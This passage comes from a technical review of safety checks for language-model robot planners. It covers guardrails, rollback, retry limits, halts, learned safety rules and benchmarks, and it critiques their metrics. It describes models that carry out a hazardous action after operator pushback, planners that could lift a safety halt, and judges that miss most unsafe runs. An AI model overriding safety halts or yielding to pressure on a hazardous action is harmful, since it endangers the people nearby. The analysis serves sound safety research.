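| Switching on a microwave with a spoon in it | Risky | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 × (0.60 + 0.24) | 2.52 |
| Picking up a cup in this kitchen | Benign | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 × (0.24 + 0.36) | 0.60 |
| Pouring water on a laptop | Risky | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 × (0.12 + 0.12) | 0.72 |

The case with the spoon comes first, as it should. But the laptop case comes second, ahead of a much more similar case, only because of its label. If the robot mostly does harmless things, the share of benign cases grows and this effect gets stronger. RoboSafe retrieves the three highest-scoring cases, which could all be risky, and this might make false blocks more likely.

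The vision-language model uses the retrieved cases as examples and writes predicates for the proposed action. For the fork, one could be:

```
any(x["material"] == "metal" for x in microwave_contents)
```

RoboSafe blocks the action if a Python interpreter evaluates the predicate as true. This makes the verdict easy to inspect, but the same model produces both the predicate and the list of objects. Once the microwave door is closed, a fork inside is no longer visible, and the recent actions reveal it only if the robot, rather than a child, put it there.

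Afterwards, RoboSafe can add the new case to its memory, provided the predicates run without an error. Running without an error doesn't show that they are true or that they test for the right thing. For example, the model might write a predicate that checks only for an object called "Fork". If a spoon is in the microwave, the predicate runs without an error and returns false. If RoboSafe stores this as a benign case, it may retrieve the case the next time a spoon is in the microwave, because both the action and the situation are similar. The paper states that the predicates are correct in most cases but gives no measurement of this.

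### What RoboSafe achieved

The main tests used three kinds of planner built on GPT-4o in AI2-THOR, the simulator of household rooms. These are the averages:

| | Without a guardrail | With RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.11% | 4.78% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96.22% | 89.00% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.00% | 36.67% |
| Long tasks carried out with a safe plan | 8.00% | 32.00% |

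RoboSafe stopped most of the hazardous instructions but moderately reduced performance on harmless tasks. It did much worse on long tasks with rules about the order of steps, although it still beat the four other guardrails tested. The reported percentages are consistent with 50 long tasks per planner. If that is the count, the number of tasks with a safe plan would have risen from 15 to 55 out of 150 across three planners, leaving 95 without one. Some of these failures may have little to do with safety, because the paper describes the tasks as hard for all the planners.

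The results may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have tuned the weights on the same data they used for the results. *RoboSafe* reports the best balance with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and one of the planners had the same scores in that comparison as in the main tests.

The paper reports 0.15 seconds per action with RoboSafe and 0.13 without it. The 0.02-second difference is too short for a call to a vision-language model, so the 0.15-second figure probably leaves out the time for writing the predicates.

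In two trials with a real robot arm, one instruction was to swing a knife and the other was to drop a wooden cube on a person lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times, but only after it had picked up the object.

### A critic that reviews finished traces

RoboSafe derives its rules about order from the instruction, while *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) derives them from earlier mistakes. A planner running on GPT-4.1 proposes one action at a time, and a program checks it against rules in temporal logic. If an action breaks a rule, the planner has to choose another. After the run, a second language model called the critic, OpenAI's o3-mini, reviews the complete trace and proposes new rules or removes old ones.

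Each new rule requires or forbids a particular next action whenever a particular situation occurs. The critic derives these rules from error messages, wasted actions, and situations in which the existing rules allowed no action. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a player needs a stone or iron pickaxe to mine iron ore. After a failed attempt, the critic can add a rule against mining iron ore without one. Another rule stops the planner from making a second wooden pickaxe, which would be harmless but pointless.

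Gokhale and colleagues tested the critic on 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark. The planner from *Inner Monologue* completed 47% of them alone and 72% with LogicGuard. The critic reviewed failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts. The most common remaining problem was overly simple predicates. For example, a robot can correctly put four plates into four boxes, one in each, in 24 ways, and a rule about individual plates has to allow all of them.

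In Minecraft, the task was to mine a diamond, starting with nothing. Without the critic, the planner succeeded in four of five runs, after 45.5 actions on average. With the critic's rules, it succeeded in all five, after an average of 35.8 actions. The share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

The paper presents failed actions as a measure of safety, but these include attempts such as mining without the right tool, which waste a step and hurt nobody. The result is good evidence that a critic can make a planner more efficient, but weak evidence that it prevents injuries. Learning from errors also requires that the robot survive the error and receive a message reporting it, and a microwave doesn't send a message saying that forks are forbidden.

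### Rollback and human override

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues propose a layer that supervises each skill from the request to the end of its execution. Each skill has a form listing its preconditions, its risk, the permissions it needs and a way to reverse it. The layer first decides whether the planner may request the skill. It then allows, modifies or denies the request, or passes it to a person. For example, it can modify a request by lowering the gripping force when people share the room. While the skill runs, a monitor checks for violations, and a recovery manager decides whether to retry, roll back, switch to a safer mode, ask the planner for a new plan or call a person.

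Rollback means returning to an earlier safe state. A program can restore the old world state in memory, but this doesn't move anything in the kitchen. The robot needs a new physical action, and for many actions none exists that would undo everything:

| Action | Possible reversal | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|
| open(microwave) | Close it | Somebody may have put something in |
| switch_on(microwave) | Switch it off | The drink is hot |
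| pick(cup) | Put it back | Another object may be in its place |
| hand_over(cup, daughter) | Ask for it back | She may have burned herself |
| pour(acid, beaker) | None | The liquids have mixed |

A reversal can be dangerous too. The sample form from Qin and colleagues gives release_and_retract as the reversal for grasping an object, so the gripper opens and the arm moves back. This is fine for a block still on the table, but it would drop a cup of hot coffee held in mid-air. The reversal therefore has to pass the same checks as any other action.

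In simulation, the layer recovered from 90.7% of the failures that the researchers introduced, but rollback succeeded in 53.3% of cases. Some skills had no reversal, while rollback of the others succeeded in 88 to 92% of attempts. The robot carried on after 22.2% of violations, down from 100%.

That last figure depends heavily on the probability, chosen by the researchers for each environment, that the simulated monitor would detect a violation. The probabilities ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 and averaged 0.6. The monitor detected 61.3% of violations with these settings, and 96.4% when the probability was set to 1 everywhere. The tests therefore show what the layer does after a detection, but not how often a real camera or force sensor would detect a violation. The monitor detected a person too close to the robot in 24.8% of cases, mainly because it checked for this only in the environment intended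 for sharing with people.

The layer also lets people approve an action in advance, interrupt it or take control of the robot. In the test, it blocked every risky action that lacked approval, whereas all of them went ahead when this feature was removed. But a program generated the approvals at random, so the test did not examine whether a tired person would approve the wrong action.

### How often to retry

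A retry helps if the failure was due to chance. If a gripper grasps a cup in 80% of independent attempts, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding within three attempts. But if the cup is stuck to the shelf, every attempt will fail. Each attempt can also do damage. If each one has a 2% chance of tipping the cup over, the chance of tipping it over within ten attempts is about 18%.

Each time the planner submits another plan after a refusal, the check may miss an unsafe one. If the check misses 5% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten different unsafe plans gets through is about 40%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) also warns that replanning takes time and may still end in an unsafe plan after repeated attempts.

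Designers therefore need a limit for both kinds of retry. Qin and colleagues point out that a recovery routine without a proper end condition can run forever. The limit should apply to the goal, because a planner could otherwise get around it by switching to the handle after three failed attempts to pick up the cup by the rim. It makes sense to restart the count only after something relevant has changed, such as someone removing the fork.

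*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluators report the retry limit and record retries separately from human help, since a robot that succeeds on its fifth attempt is different from one that succeeds on its first.

### When a halt must be final

Some halts should last until a person has checked the robot and its surroundings. These are halts where somebody is hurt, an abort condition such as smoke is met, or a sensor fails and the world state is no longer reliable. A better plan can't fix any of these problems. SafeGate's monitor is stricter and halts permanently after any violation, which can leave a robot standing in a hallway after a minor one.

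A final halt must stop the motors and prevent the planner from restarting them. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, separately counts cases in which a model declines a hazardous action, then carries it out because the operator pushes back. If the planner could lift the halt, a user might persuade it to do so.

The planner also needs a way to stop when a task is dangerous. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a control loop whose only exit was for unachievable goals. The model could recognise the danger when asked about it directly, but the loop didn't include that question. The paper therefore recommends a separate safety check and warns against relying on the "give up" command. Its test was small, with one model, one robot and 15 hazardous decisions per condition.

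A halt can also come from outside the robot. In *SayDo*, the model provider's own safety filter ended at least one turn of Claude Fable 5.2 in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes, all in tasks about preparing buffer solutions or cleaning up. The robot's controller must have a safe fallback, because the planner may stop responding while the gripper is holding an open bottle. If the supervising layer crashes, Qin and colleagues stop all actions by default, though they acknowledge that stopping can cause harm when time is short.

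The meaning of "stop" depends on the hardware. The arm in the RoboSafe trials picks things up with a suction pump, so if a halt had switched off the pump along with the motors, the arm would have dropped the cube it was holding.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges the responses in a fixed order for a moment when no proposed action is permitted:

```
1  Brake to a safe stop.
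2  Reverse a short distance, to the last state
   that had a permitted action.
3  Ask the planner for more options.
4  Call a person who can steer the robot remotely.
```

The order suits a mobile robot because braking gives it time for everything else. Reversing can return the robot to an earlier position in a hallway, but it can't undo a coffee spill. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each step in the order, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't much use.

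### Stuck without breaking a rule

A robot can obey every rule and still make no progress. Suppose it is holding a hot, open drink for a four-year-old and the kitchen has no lid. The planner proposes goto(daughter), which the check rejects, then proposes waiting, which the check allows, and then proposes goto(daughter) again. Unless hot(cup) expires, this loop can continue long after the drink has cooled. A retry limit that counts only consecutive rejections won't end it, because each wait resets the count.

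Motion filters can cause a similar problem. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a controller with a fixed plan kept steering a simulated arm towards an obstacle while the filter kept pushing the arm away. The arm jittered in front of the obstacle and never finished the task.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that keeps evaluating plans but doesn't take the first step. This can happen when several constraints block one another, the alternatives are almost equally good, and committing to one carries a small penalty. Waiting then scores slightly better every time. A program can detect this by comparing how long the robot plans with how long it moves. The suggested remedy is to commit to one alternative for several steps, unless the risk rises above a limit or the robot discovers an obstacle.

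Commitment doesn't help if the rules allow no action. Two of LogicGuard's published Minecraft rules can conflict like this. One requires the planner to mine a diamond if diamonds are nearby and it has an iron pickaxe ready. The other requires it to make a crafting table if it has four planks and there is no table nearby or in its inventory. If both conditions are true, no next action satisfies both rules. LogicGuard then falls back on a minimal set of handwritten rules, but the version with the *Inner Monologue* planner had no such set.

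LogicGuard also removes a rule that has blocked the planner more than a set number of times. This is sensible for a rule against making a second pickaxe, but with the rule about metal in the microwave, it would let the planner put metal in after enough blocked attempts. The designer should therefore mark each rule as serving safety or efficiency and let the system drop only the efficiency rules automatically.

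In the hot drink example, the robot needs another task that it can complete without breaking a rule. If a few proposals haven't brought the cup any closer to the daughter, the robot could put the cup on a high shelf and tell the parent where it is.

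## Keeping and revising what the robot learns from experience

A robot can remember what it learns about a place. If it has searched the kitchen for a lid and found none, it should not have to search again the next day. It can also keep models of what each action requires and changes, and correct its safety rules.

| Knowledge | Usual form | Example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a place | Knowledge graph, often with an ontology | inside(lid, top_drawer) | This kitchen, until someone moves the lid |
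| Models of actions | Preconditions and effects | Opening a microwave takes an empty gripper | Similar microwaves and grippers |
| Safety rules | Guards, invariants and abort conditions | No metal in a running microwave | Any kitchen with a microwave |

A person can read each of these entries, delete a wrong one without changing the rest, and copy a useful one to another robot. This is much harder with knowledge stored across a neural network's weights.

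Sentences in a prompt are readable too, but the planner may not follow them. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the same lessons from past failures either as sentences or as guards. One test was ScienceWorld, a text game about school experiments, where focusing on another object before focusing on the thermometer can end the episode at once. The agent broke a rule in 70% of episodes when it had the lessons as sentences, the same rate as without them, and in 0% when it had the guards. The 70% is more informative than the 0%, because the guards also counted the violations and so the 0% shows little more than that they worked as programmed.

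### Facts about a place

Like the scene graphs described earlier, a knowledge graph stores facts as links between objects, and a robot can keep it from one task to the next. An ontology defines classes of objects and what can be inferred about their members. Suppose the graph contains only in(fork_3, microwave). If the ontology states that forks are cutlery and that cutlery counts as metal unless the record names another material, a program can derive metal(fork_3), and rule 1 blocks the microwave. A wrong entry in the ontology, such as "all mugs are ceramic", mislabels every steel mug in the house, and correcting that entry fixes them all.

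Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, keep a graph in which every object has changing states, such as "open", and fixed tags, such as "flammable". Their safety rules use only the tags, so a rule against flammable objects next to heat sources covers both a tea towel by the stove and a newspaper by a candle, if the tags are correct.

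After each action, a vision-language model updates only the part of the graph around the objects the robot has just handled or intends to handle next. The rest keeps its old values, so a stove that the robot can no longer see stays recorded as on. This keeps hidden hazards on record, but it also preserves outdated facts. If somebody puts a rag on the stove while the robot is at the sink, the graph may not show it. As with the view into the microwave, the designer can make such values expire.

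When one of the rules matches, the system advises the planner on how to remove the hazard, for example by wiping a dusty plate before putting food on it. After the task, a program checks the stored graphs to see whether the hazard disappeared, and the system uses the result to improve its advice. Sima and colleagues tested this on IS-Bench, a set of harmless household tasks during which hazards arise. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, they report a 30.3% gain in the rate of tasks completed safely. However, the check relies on graphs written by the vision model, so if the model mistakes a dripping tap for a closed one, the system may store a failed remedy as a success.

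In *From Language to Action* (2026), a robot had to put all objects on a shelf, and several models tried to include the television. A record of that failure can stop the robot from trying again. But the models sometimes treated failed recoveries as successful, so the record should be based on a new observation rather than the planner's output.

### Learning what an action needs and changes

Developers usually write preconditions and effects by hand, but a robot can also learn them by trying an action under different conditions.

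*CausGround* (2026) describes a system that compares successful attempts with failed ones. It keeps conditions that consistently separate the two and effects that consistently follow the action, then sorts them by how widely they apply. For example, "the door is open afterwards" holds for both fridges and microwaves, so the system treats it as general knowledge about opening. It records a condition found in only one fridge as specific to that fridge.

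This knowledge raised the average success rate in VirtualHome from 24.9% to 53.3%. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household manipulation, it raised the rate from 43.0% to 57.0% when the planner could replan. But plans that Qwen3.5-27B wrote in one go for RoboCasa succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without the knowledge.

Comparing attempts can only identify conditions that varied between them. If the gripper was empty in every attempt, the system can't learn from the data that it must be empty. The system also reads its states from ordinary colour images, so it could miss that switch_on(microwave) makes the cup hot, an effect that the check of rule 2 relies on.

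### NeSyC: a language model proposes, a solver tests

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, divide the learning between a language model and a symbolic tool:

1. A language model turns each recorded step into a state before the action, the action and a state after it. Each case also has a label for whether the action worked.
2. The model looks at a small random batch of cases and proposes general preconditions and effects.
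3. The solver clingo, which works on logic programs, tests each proposal against all recorded cases.
4. The model receives the result and revises its proposals. After a set number of rounds, the system adopts the version with the best score.

The score rewards a rule for accepting actions that worked and penalises it for accepting actions that failed:

```
score  =  share of successful cases the rule accepts
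        − share of failed cases the rule accepts
```

Suppose a robot has opened the microwave eight times and failed four times. The counts are invented:

| Proposed condition for open(microwave) | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the microwave | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 0.00 |
| It is at the microwave and its gripper is empty | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
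| The same, and the kitchen light is on | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.38 |

The condition about the light rules out the last failure but rejects five attempts that worked, so NeSyC does not choose it. NeSyC also gives more weight to cases from the current surroundings than to older ones.

Once it has its rules, NeSyC uses clingo to compute a plan. If an action fails, the system adds the case to its records and revises the rules again. A real robot using NeSyC had to tidy a desk, but its starting experience contained nothing about picking up the blocks of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The robot failed at first, then finished the task after the system revised its rules.

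The main tests used GPT-4o in four simulated environments. AutoGen is a framework in which several language model agents work together, and CLMASP plans with expert-written action rules. In the changing setting, object states, goals and preconditions changed unpredictably during a task.

| Tasks completed | AutoGen | CLMASP | NeSyC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, static | 58.5% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| ALFWorld, changing | 30.9% | 23.8% | 70.7% |
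| VirtualHome, static | 44.3% | 76.4% | 82.3% |
| VirtualHome, changing | 18.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Minecraft, static | 51.1% | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Minecraft, changing | 25.6% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| RLBench (robot arm), static | 43.3% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| RLBench (robot arm), changing | 21.7% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

CLMASP's expert rules did better than NeSyC's learned ones in three of the four static environments, but they failed badly once the preconditions changed, because CLMASP has no way to revise them. In a smaller ALFWorld test, mislabelling some of the experience did not change NeSyC's success rate of 90.9%, whereas errors in CLMASP's expert knowledge lowered its success rate from 97.0% to 69.7%.

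Repeated testing accounts for much of the gain. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 64.2% with the first round of rules to 90.2% with the revised rules. With the small model Llama-3-8B, it fell from 43.9% to 40.2% after revision. Choi and colleagues attribute this drop to rule conflicts and errors that the small model couldn't resolve.

Results on the real robot were much weaker. When a language model judged only whether each action had worked, the robot completed 22.2% of tasks in a static setting and 11.1% in a changing one. When the model also described why an action had failed, the robot completed 44.4% of tasks in the changing setting, compared with 55.6% when a person described the cause. The completion rate fell to 33.3% when the model also added corrected experiences, but rose to 66.7% when a person added them. These percentages are consistent with nine trials per condition, in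 which case one more success would raise a rate by about 11 points.

None of these tests measured safety, and NeSyC couldn't learn rule 1 this way. Switching on a microwave with a fork inside counts as a successful action, so the rule "no metal inside" would get a lower score for excluding it.

### NeSyPr: faster plans and less to inspect

A symbolic planner can be too slow for a moving robot, and a large model may need a network connection. *NeSyPr* (Choi, Kim and Woo, 2025) therefore trains a small language model to reproduce a symbolic planner's plans for example tasks. During training, the model also learns a "procedure book", a fixed collection of vectors (short lists of numbers). After training, the model plans without the symbolic planner. It replaces each piece of its working memory with the nearest vector from the book and uses the combination to write the next action.

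NeSyPr, using a 1-billion-parameter model, completed 73.2% of tasks and took 1.2 seconds per plan. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 completed 26.5% and took 209 seconds. A more elaborate method running on GPT-4.1 completed 92.1% but took 22 seconds. NeSyPr also completed, within a 5-second limit, about half of the tasks for which the symbolic planner needed more than 10 seconds.

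The drawback of NeSyPr is that nobody can read its procedure book. The symbolic planner had explicit entries, such as "the door must be closed before switch_on", which a person could check and correct. In NeSyPr, the same knowledge may be spread over dozens of vectors. A heatmap in the paper shows that similar tasks use similar vectors, but it doesn't show what condition each vector stands for, so a person who finds an error can't fix it by editing an entry. The vectors also belong to one trained model, which makes them hard to transfer to another.

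NeSyPr keeps adapting after training by storing vectors from successful and failed tasks and favouring actions that resemble the successes. The only label is whether the task succeeded, so a plan that heated the cup next to a fork could count as a good example.

The finished plan is still a list of named actions, so a separate program can test it against rules 1 to 3 as before. A designer who wants the speed of NeSyPr should therefore keep the safety rules and the action models they depend on outside the compiled model, where people can still read them.

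### AutoSpec: revising rules from labelled traces

NeSyC learns from actions that fail, so it can miss a dangerous action that succeeds. *AutoSpec* instead relies on people to label recorded traces as safe or unsafe. It starts from existing rules in AgentSpec's format and looks for traces on which the rules and the labels disagree. A disagreement means either that the rules are too narrow and missed a hazard, or that a rule is too broad and blocked something safe.

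The next step uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. A solver called ILASP receives the predicates that were true during each of these traces. It searches for the smallest combination that is true in the missed hazards and false in the false blocks. The result suggests which predicates to use in four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Effect on the rule |
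|---|---|
| Add a condition | Blocks fewer actions |
| Add an exception | Blocks fewer actions |
| Add a separate branch | Blocks more actions |
| Drop a condition | Blocks more actions |

AutoSpec tries the candidate edits on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves the score. The main score is F1, which here is:

```
F1  =  2 × caught / ( 2 × caught + false blocks + missed hazards )
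```

Take a rule that stops the robot from handing anybody a hot drink. Suppose it has caught 40 hazards, caused 20 false blocks and missed 10 hazards:

```
before   80 / (80 + 20 + 10)  =  0.73
```

In 18 of the 20 false blocks, the cup had a lid. The solver finds that covered(x) is true in these traces and in none of the missed hazards, so AutoSpec adds the exception "unless the cup is covered". The rule still catches the same 40 hazards, but only 2 false blocks remain:

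```
after    80 / (80 + 2 + 10)   =  0.87
```

The ten missed hazards also remain. All involved bowls of hot soup, which the predicate drink(x) doesn't include. AutoSpec could add a separate branch to cover them in a later round.

The robot test of AutoSpec used 100 traces of simulated household tasks, 52 of them unsafe. The original expert rules caught 17 of the unsafe traces and blocked no safe ones, for an F1 of 0.49. After five rounds, the revised rules caught 49 and blocked 4 safe traces, for an F1 of 0.93. Without inductive logic programming, the same procedure caught only 26.

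The paper describes the 0.93 as a result on held-out data, meaning traces not used to revise the rules. But 49 caught and 3 missed add up to all 52 unsafe traces in the set, and the paper reports the same score for the traces that were used to revise the rules. The score therefore probably shows how well the rules fit data they had already been adjusted to. In a separate experiment, rules learned from 70% of the traces and tested on the other 30% had an F1 of 0.84. That score is consistent with 16 caught hazards, 2 missed hazards and 4 false blocks among 30 traces, which would mean the rules blocked 4 of 12 safe tasks.

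Rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec's format missed two thirds of the unsafe traces in this test, although AgentSpec's own handwritten rules had missed none in the earlier test on the same benchmark, SafeAgentBench. Part of the difference may come from what the annotators counted as unsafe, which included approaching a danger zone without precautions.

### What the score leaves out

F1 gives false blocks and missed hazards equal weight, even though a missed hazard can burn a child, while a false block only means that somebody has to fetch their own coffee. The next table compares the lid exception with two other revisions of the same rule. The last column uses a designer's judgment that one missed hazard is as bad as ten false blocks.

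| Revision | Caught | False blocks | Missed | F1 | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.73 | 120 |
| Exception for cups with a lid | 40 | 2 | 10 | 0.87 | 102 |
| Branch for hot soup | 49 | 20 | 1 | 0.82 | 30 |
| Exception for all adults | 38 | 0 | 12 | 0.86 | 120 |

F1 ranks the soup branch last of the three revisions, although that branch prevents nine more accidents. F1 also ranks the exception for adults above no change, even though the exception lets through two hazards the old rule caught, including a full cup for a grandfather whose hands shake. When two edits have the same F1, AutoSpec chooses the one with higher precision, meaning a larger share of its blocks are justified. AutoSpec can combine edits and run several rounds, so it might find both the lid exception and the soup branch. But the score still allows AutoSpec to give up real protection for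 fewer interruptions.

Weights would help, but an exception may also be based on very few cases. The lid exception came from 18 harmless handovers. Even if 15% of covered cups were dangerous, for example because the lid was only resting on top, about one in 20 samples of 18 handovers would still be all harmless. If all 18 came from the same family with the same travel mug, they are even weaker evidence about other cups.

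A false block is also hard to label with certainty. The rule stopped the action, so nobody saw what would have happened. The annotator has to judge from the recorded scene, which may not show details such as a loose lid.

Finally, edits can use only predicates that someone has already defined. AutoSpec's libraries contain 16 to 24 predicates per domain, such as carrying_liquid and near_danger_zone. If the library has no predicate that is true of soup, the solver can't separate the ten missed hazards from harmless meals, however many traces it receives. *AutoSpec* suggests using such remaining errors to identify where the library needs a new predicate. Someone then has to write the predicate and find a sensor or model that can reliably determine its value.

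### Accepting a change

A system should therefore treat a learned rule as a proposal. The designer first has to decide what the system may change by itself:

| Change | Condition for accepting it |
|---|---|
| A fact about the kitchen | The robot has observed it |
| A precondition or effect | It fits the recorded cases, and a person approves it if a safety rule depends on it |
| A stricter safety rule | A person approves it, and it doesn't block actions such as switch_off(microwave) |
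| An exception or a weaker safety rule | It passes a replay of old hazards, and a person approves it |
| A fixed rule, such as rule 1 | People repeat the risk assessment |

For example, a person should approve any change to the effect hot(x) of switch_on, because rule 2 depends on that effect. A stricter rule needs approval too, since a new guard can leave the robot stuck with something dangerous in its gripper.

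Before anybody reviews a proposal, a program can replay old traces to see which actions the new rule would block. Zhao and colleagues do this in MetaAct without running the language model or the environment again. They accept a new set of guards only if it would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed runs. The guards may also block no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in a set of reference runs, with a limit of 10% for successful runs alone. If the guards fail, the language model receives the wrongly blocked actions as examples and tries again, for at most three rounds. The successful runs are essential, because when the model learned from failures alone in a simulated online shop, its proposal wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs.

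These thresholds are suitable for improving task completion but not for guarding against rare hazards. A fork in the microwave might appear in one failed run out of 500, so a guard against it would fall far short of the 30% threshold and the test would reject it. The runs that MetaAct counts as successful can also include dangerous ones. If the robot brought a small child an open hot drink and nobody got burned, the run might count as a success, and a guard against doing so would look like a mistake.

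For safety rules, the replay should instead require that the new version stops every hazard the old one stopped. This would reject the exception for adults, which misses two of those hazards. Logs alone aren't enough for this test, because a working guard keeps dangerous cases out of them. The designer should add handwritten cases for every fixed rule, including a fork, a spoon inside a cup and a steel mug. Replay still can't show what the planner will do under a changed rule, because the old trace records only how it acted under the old one.

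Symbols make the human review easier. For rules built from a limited set of predicates, a solver can list exactly which situations the old rule blocked and the new one allows. For the lid exception, the reviewer might see this:

```
newly allowed    hand_over(x, p)  if  drink(x), hot(x), covered(x)
includes         p is a small child
based on         18 traces, all from one household
unchanged        40 hazards caught, 10 missed
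```

The reviewer can now ask whether a four-year-old should get a hot drink just because it has a lid. *AutoSpec* reports that ten practitioners rated its rules 4.97 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations. But the participants already knew whether each trace was safe, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous exception without that information. The reviewer should also be someone other than the user whose request the rule blocked. SafeGate lacks this safeguard when it asks users to write new hazard templates.

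Each accepted version of a rule should be stored with its date, the traces it is based on and the name of the person who approved it. For every action, the robot's log should record which versions of the rule, the predicates and the vision model were in use. A new vision model can change what covered(x) means in practice even if nobody edits the rule, so it calls for another replay. After an accident, the designer can restore the previous version while people look for the cause.

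A designer can also test a weaker rule before adopting it. The old rule stays in force, and a program records each blocked action that the new one would have allowed. After a month, the record for the lid exception might include two cups topped with saucers that the vision model mistook for lids. The designer could then define a new predicate, lid_locked(x), and test an exception that uses it instead.

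## Measuring whether the checks work

Testers can use a log to see what a new rule would have changed in one household, but not to find hazards that the system never detected. To find those, they need test cases for which somebody has decided beforehand what the robot should do.

### What to count

| Measure | Calculation | How a bad system can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Unsafe cases let through ÷ all unsafe cases | It refuses everything |
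| False blocks | Safe cases stopped ÷ all safe cases | It allows everything |
| Task success | Safe tasks finished ÷ all safe tasks | It allows everything and has a capable planner |
| Suitable deferral | Questions asked when needed ÷ all cases that need one | It asks about everything |
| Delay | Extra time per action | A few very slow checks disappear in the average |

For their simulated household tasks, Obi and colleagues define the crash rate as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator. SafeGate executed none of the 30 hazardous tasks, so its crash rate on them is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, rather than the published 0%.

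A check can also block an action for the wrong reason. A check that stops a robot from microwaving a fork only because it mistakes the fork for a knife may still let the robot microwave a spoon. *RoboSafe* counts a refusal as accurate only if the stated reason is correct. By that standard, its guardrail refused 89.89% of hazardous instructions, while 4.78% went ahead. In the remaining 5%, the guardrail gave a wrong reason or the plan failed on its own.

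Deferrals also need to be tested for quality, because an agent can ask a question such as "Are you sure?" without finding out the daughter's age. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a request for clarification only if the question would settle the uncertainty. It also distinguishes clarification from five other responses: proceeding, refusing, proceeding with safeguards, recovering from a failure and handing over to a person.

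The measured delay depends on which steps are timed. In AgentSpec's own tests, evaluating its predicates took about a millisecond. In RoboSafe's tests, a step took 0.23 seconds with AgentSpec and 0.13 seconds without it. Testers should time the whole path from the planner's proposal to the motor command, including any call to a vision model, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

### Two household benchmarks

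Several of the systems described so far used *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 750 tasks for the household simulator AI2-THOR. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, and people reviewed every instruction.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, hazardous | 300 | "Break the vase" |
| Detailed, safe | 300 | Harmless tasks of similar length |
| Abstract, hazardous | 100, each in four wordings | From "causing an explosion hazard" to putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on |
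| Long | 50 | Cook a potato, switch the burner off within two steps, then water a plant |

The benchmark scores a run in two ways. A program can check the final state of the simulated room, such as whether the vase is broken. But AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, so the program can't detect whether the robot poured water on a laptop. So GPT-4 also reads the instruction and the plan and judges whether the plan would work.

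The two scores often disagree. An agent called Lota-Bench succeeded at 60% of the detailed hazardous tasks according to the simulator, but only 38% according to GPT-4. Another agent, MLDT, succeeded at 54% according to the simulator and 69% according to GPT-4, so the scoring method changes which agent looks more dangerous.

None of the nine agents refused more than 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. CoELA refused none of them, yet it achieved the dangerous goal in only 16% of cases by the simulator's count. This low rate doesn't show caution, since CoELA also left 96% of the long tasks unfinished. A better planner in the same robot would probably cause more harm, so testers should always run the planner both with and without the check.

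SafeMindBench, the benchmark in *SAFEMIND*, replaces the simulator with still images. Its 5,558 samples fall into four groups:

- 2,810 samples pair one image with a dangerous instruction and a safe one.
- 1,500 pair one harmless instruction with a safe image and a dangerous one. "Turn on the microwave" is fine until there is a cat inside.
- 498 contain several subtasks that are safe only in a certain order.
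- 750 state a safety requirement in the instruction, such as pouring oil into the pan within two steps of switching on the stove.

The paired images help test whether a check uses the image at all. A system that ignores the image must give the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it gets one wrong. For the harmless instructions in dangerous scenes, the benchmark also measures how often the agent avoids the danger and still finishes the task, so an agent can't score well on this measure by refusing.

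DALL·E 3 generated the scenes as still images, and a GPT-4 judge compares the planned actions with the expected ones. This tests whether the plan looks right for the picture, but not whether a robot would notice a cat from across a real kitchen.

### When a language model keeps the score

Cui and colleagues compared five model judges with human experts on 400 responses. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in about 93% of cases, and the weakest judge in 85%. The judges' task was much easier than finding an unknown hazard, because they had a reference answer and explicit criteria, and every response in the sample had already chosen the right kind of action.

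A harder test gave a much worse result. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of a Claude Opus 4.7 judge with those of a program that tests temporal logic formulas. The judge labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but mislabelled nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or naming the wrong problem.

Suppose a robot behaves dangerously in 40 of 100 runs. A judge with these error rates would correctly identify about 7 of them and wrongly flag 3 of the 60 safe runs:

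```
0.17 × 40  +  0.05 × 60   =   7 + 3   =   10
```

A report based on this judge would give a danger rate of about 10%, a quarter of the true figure. The gap would be smaller if the report also counted runs in which the judge flagged danger in the wrong place. Either way, people should review a sample of the runs a judge labels safe, since most of its errors are there.

### Testing the rule, the plan and the movement separately

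SENTINEL's own scoring uses temporal logic at three levels. In the case of rule 1 for the cup, the tests would work like this:

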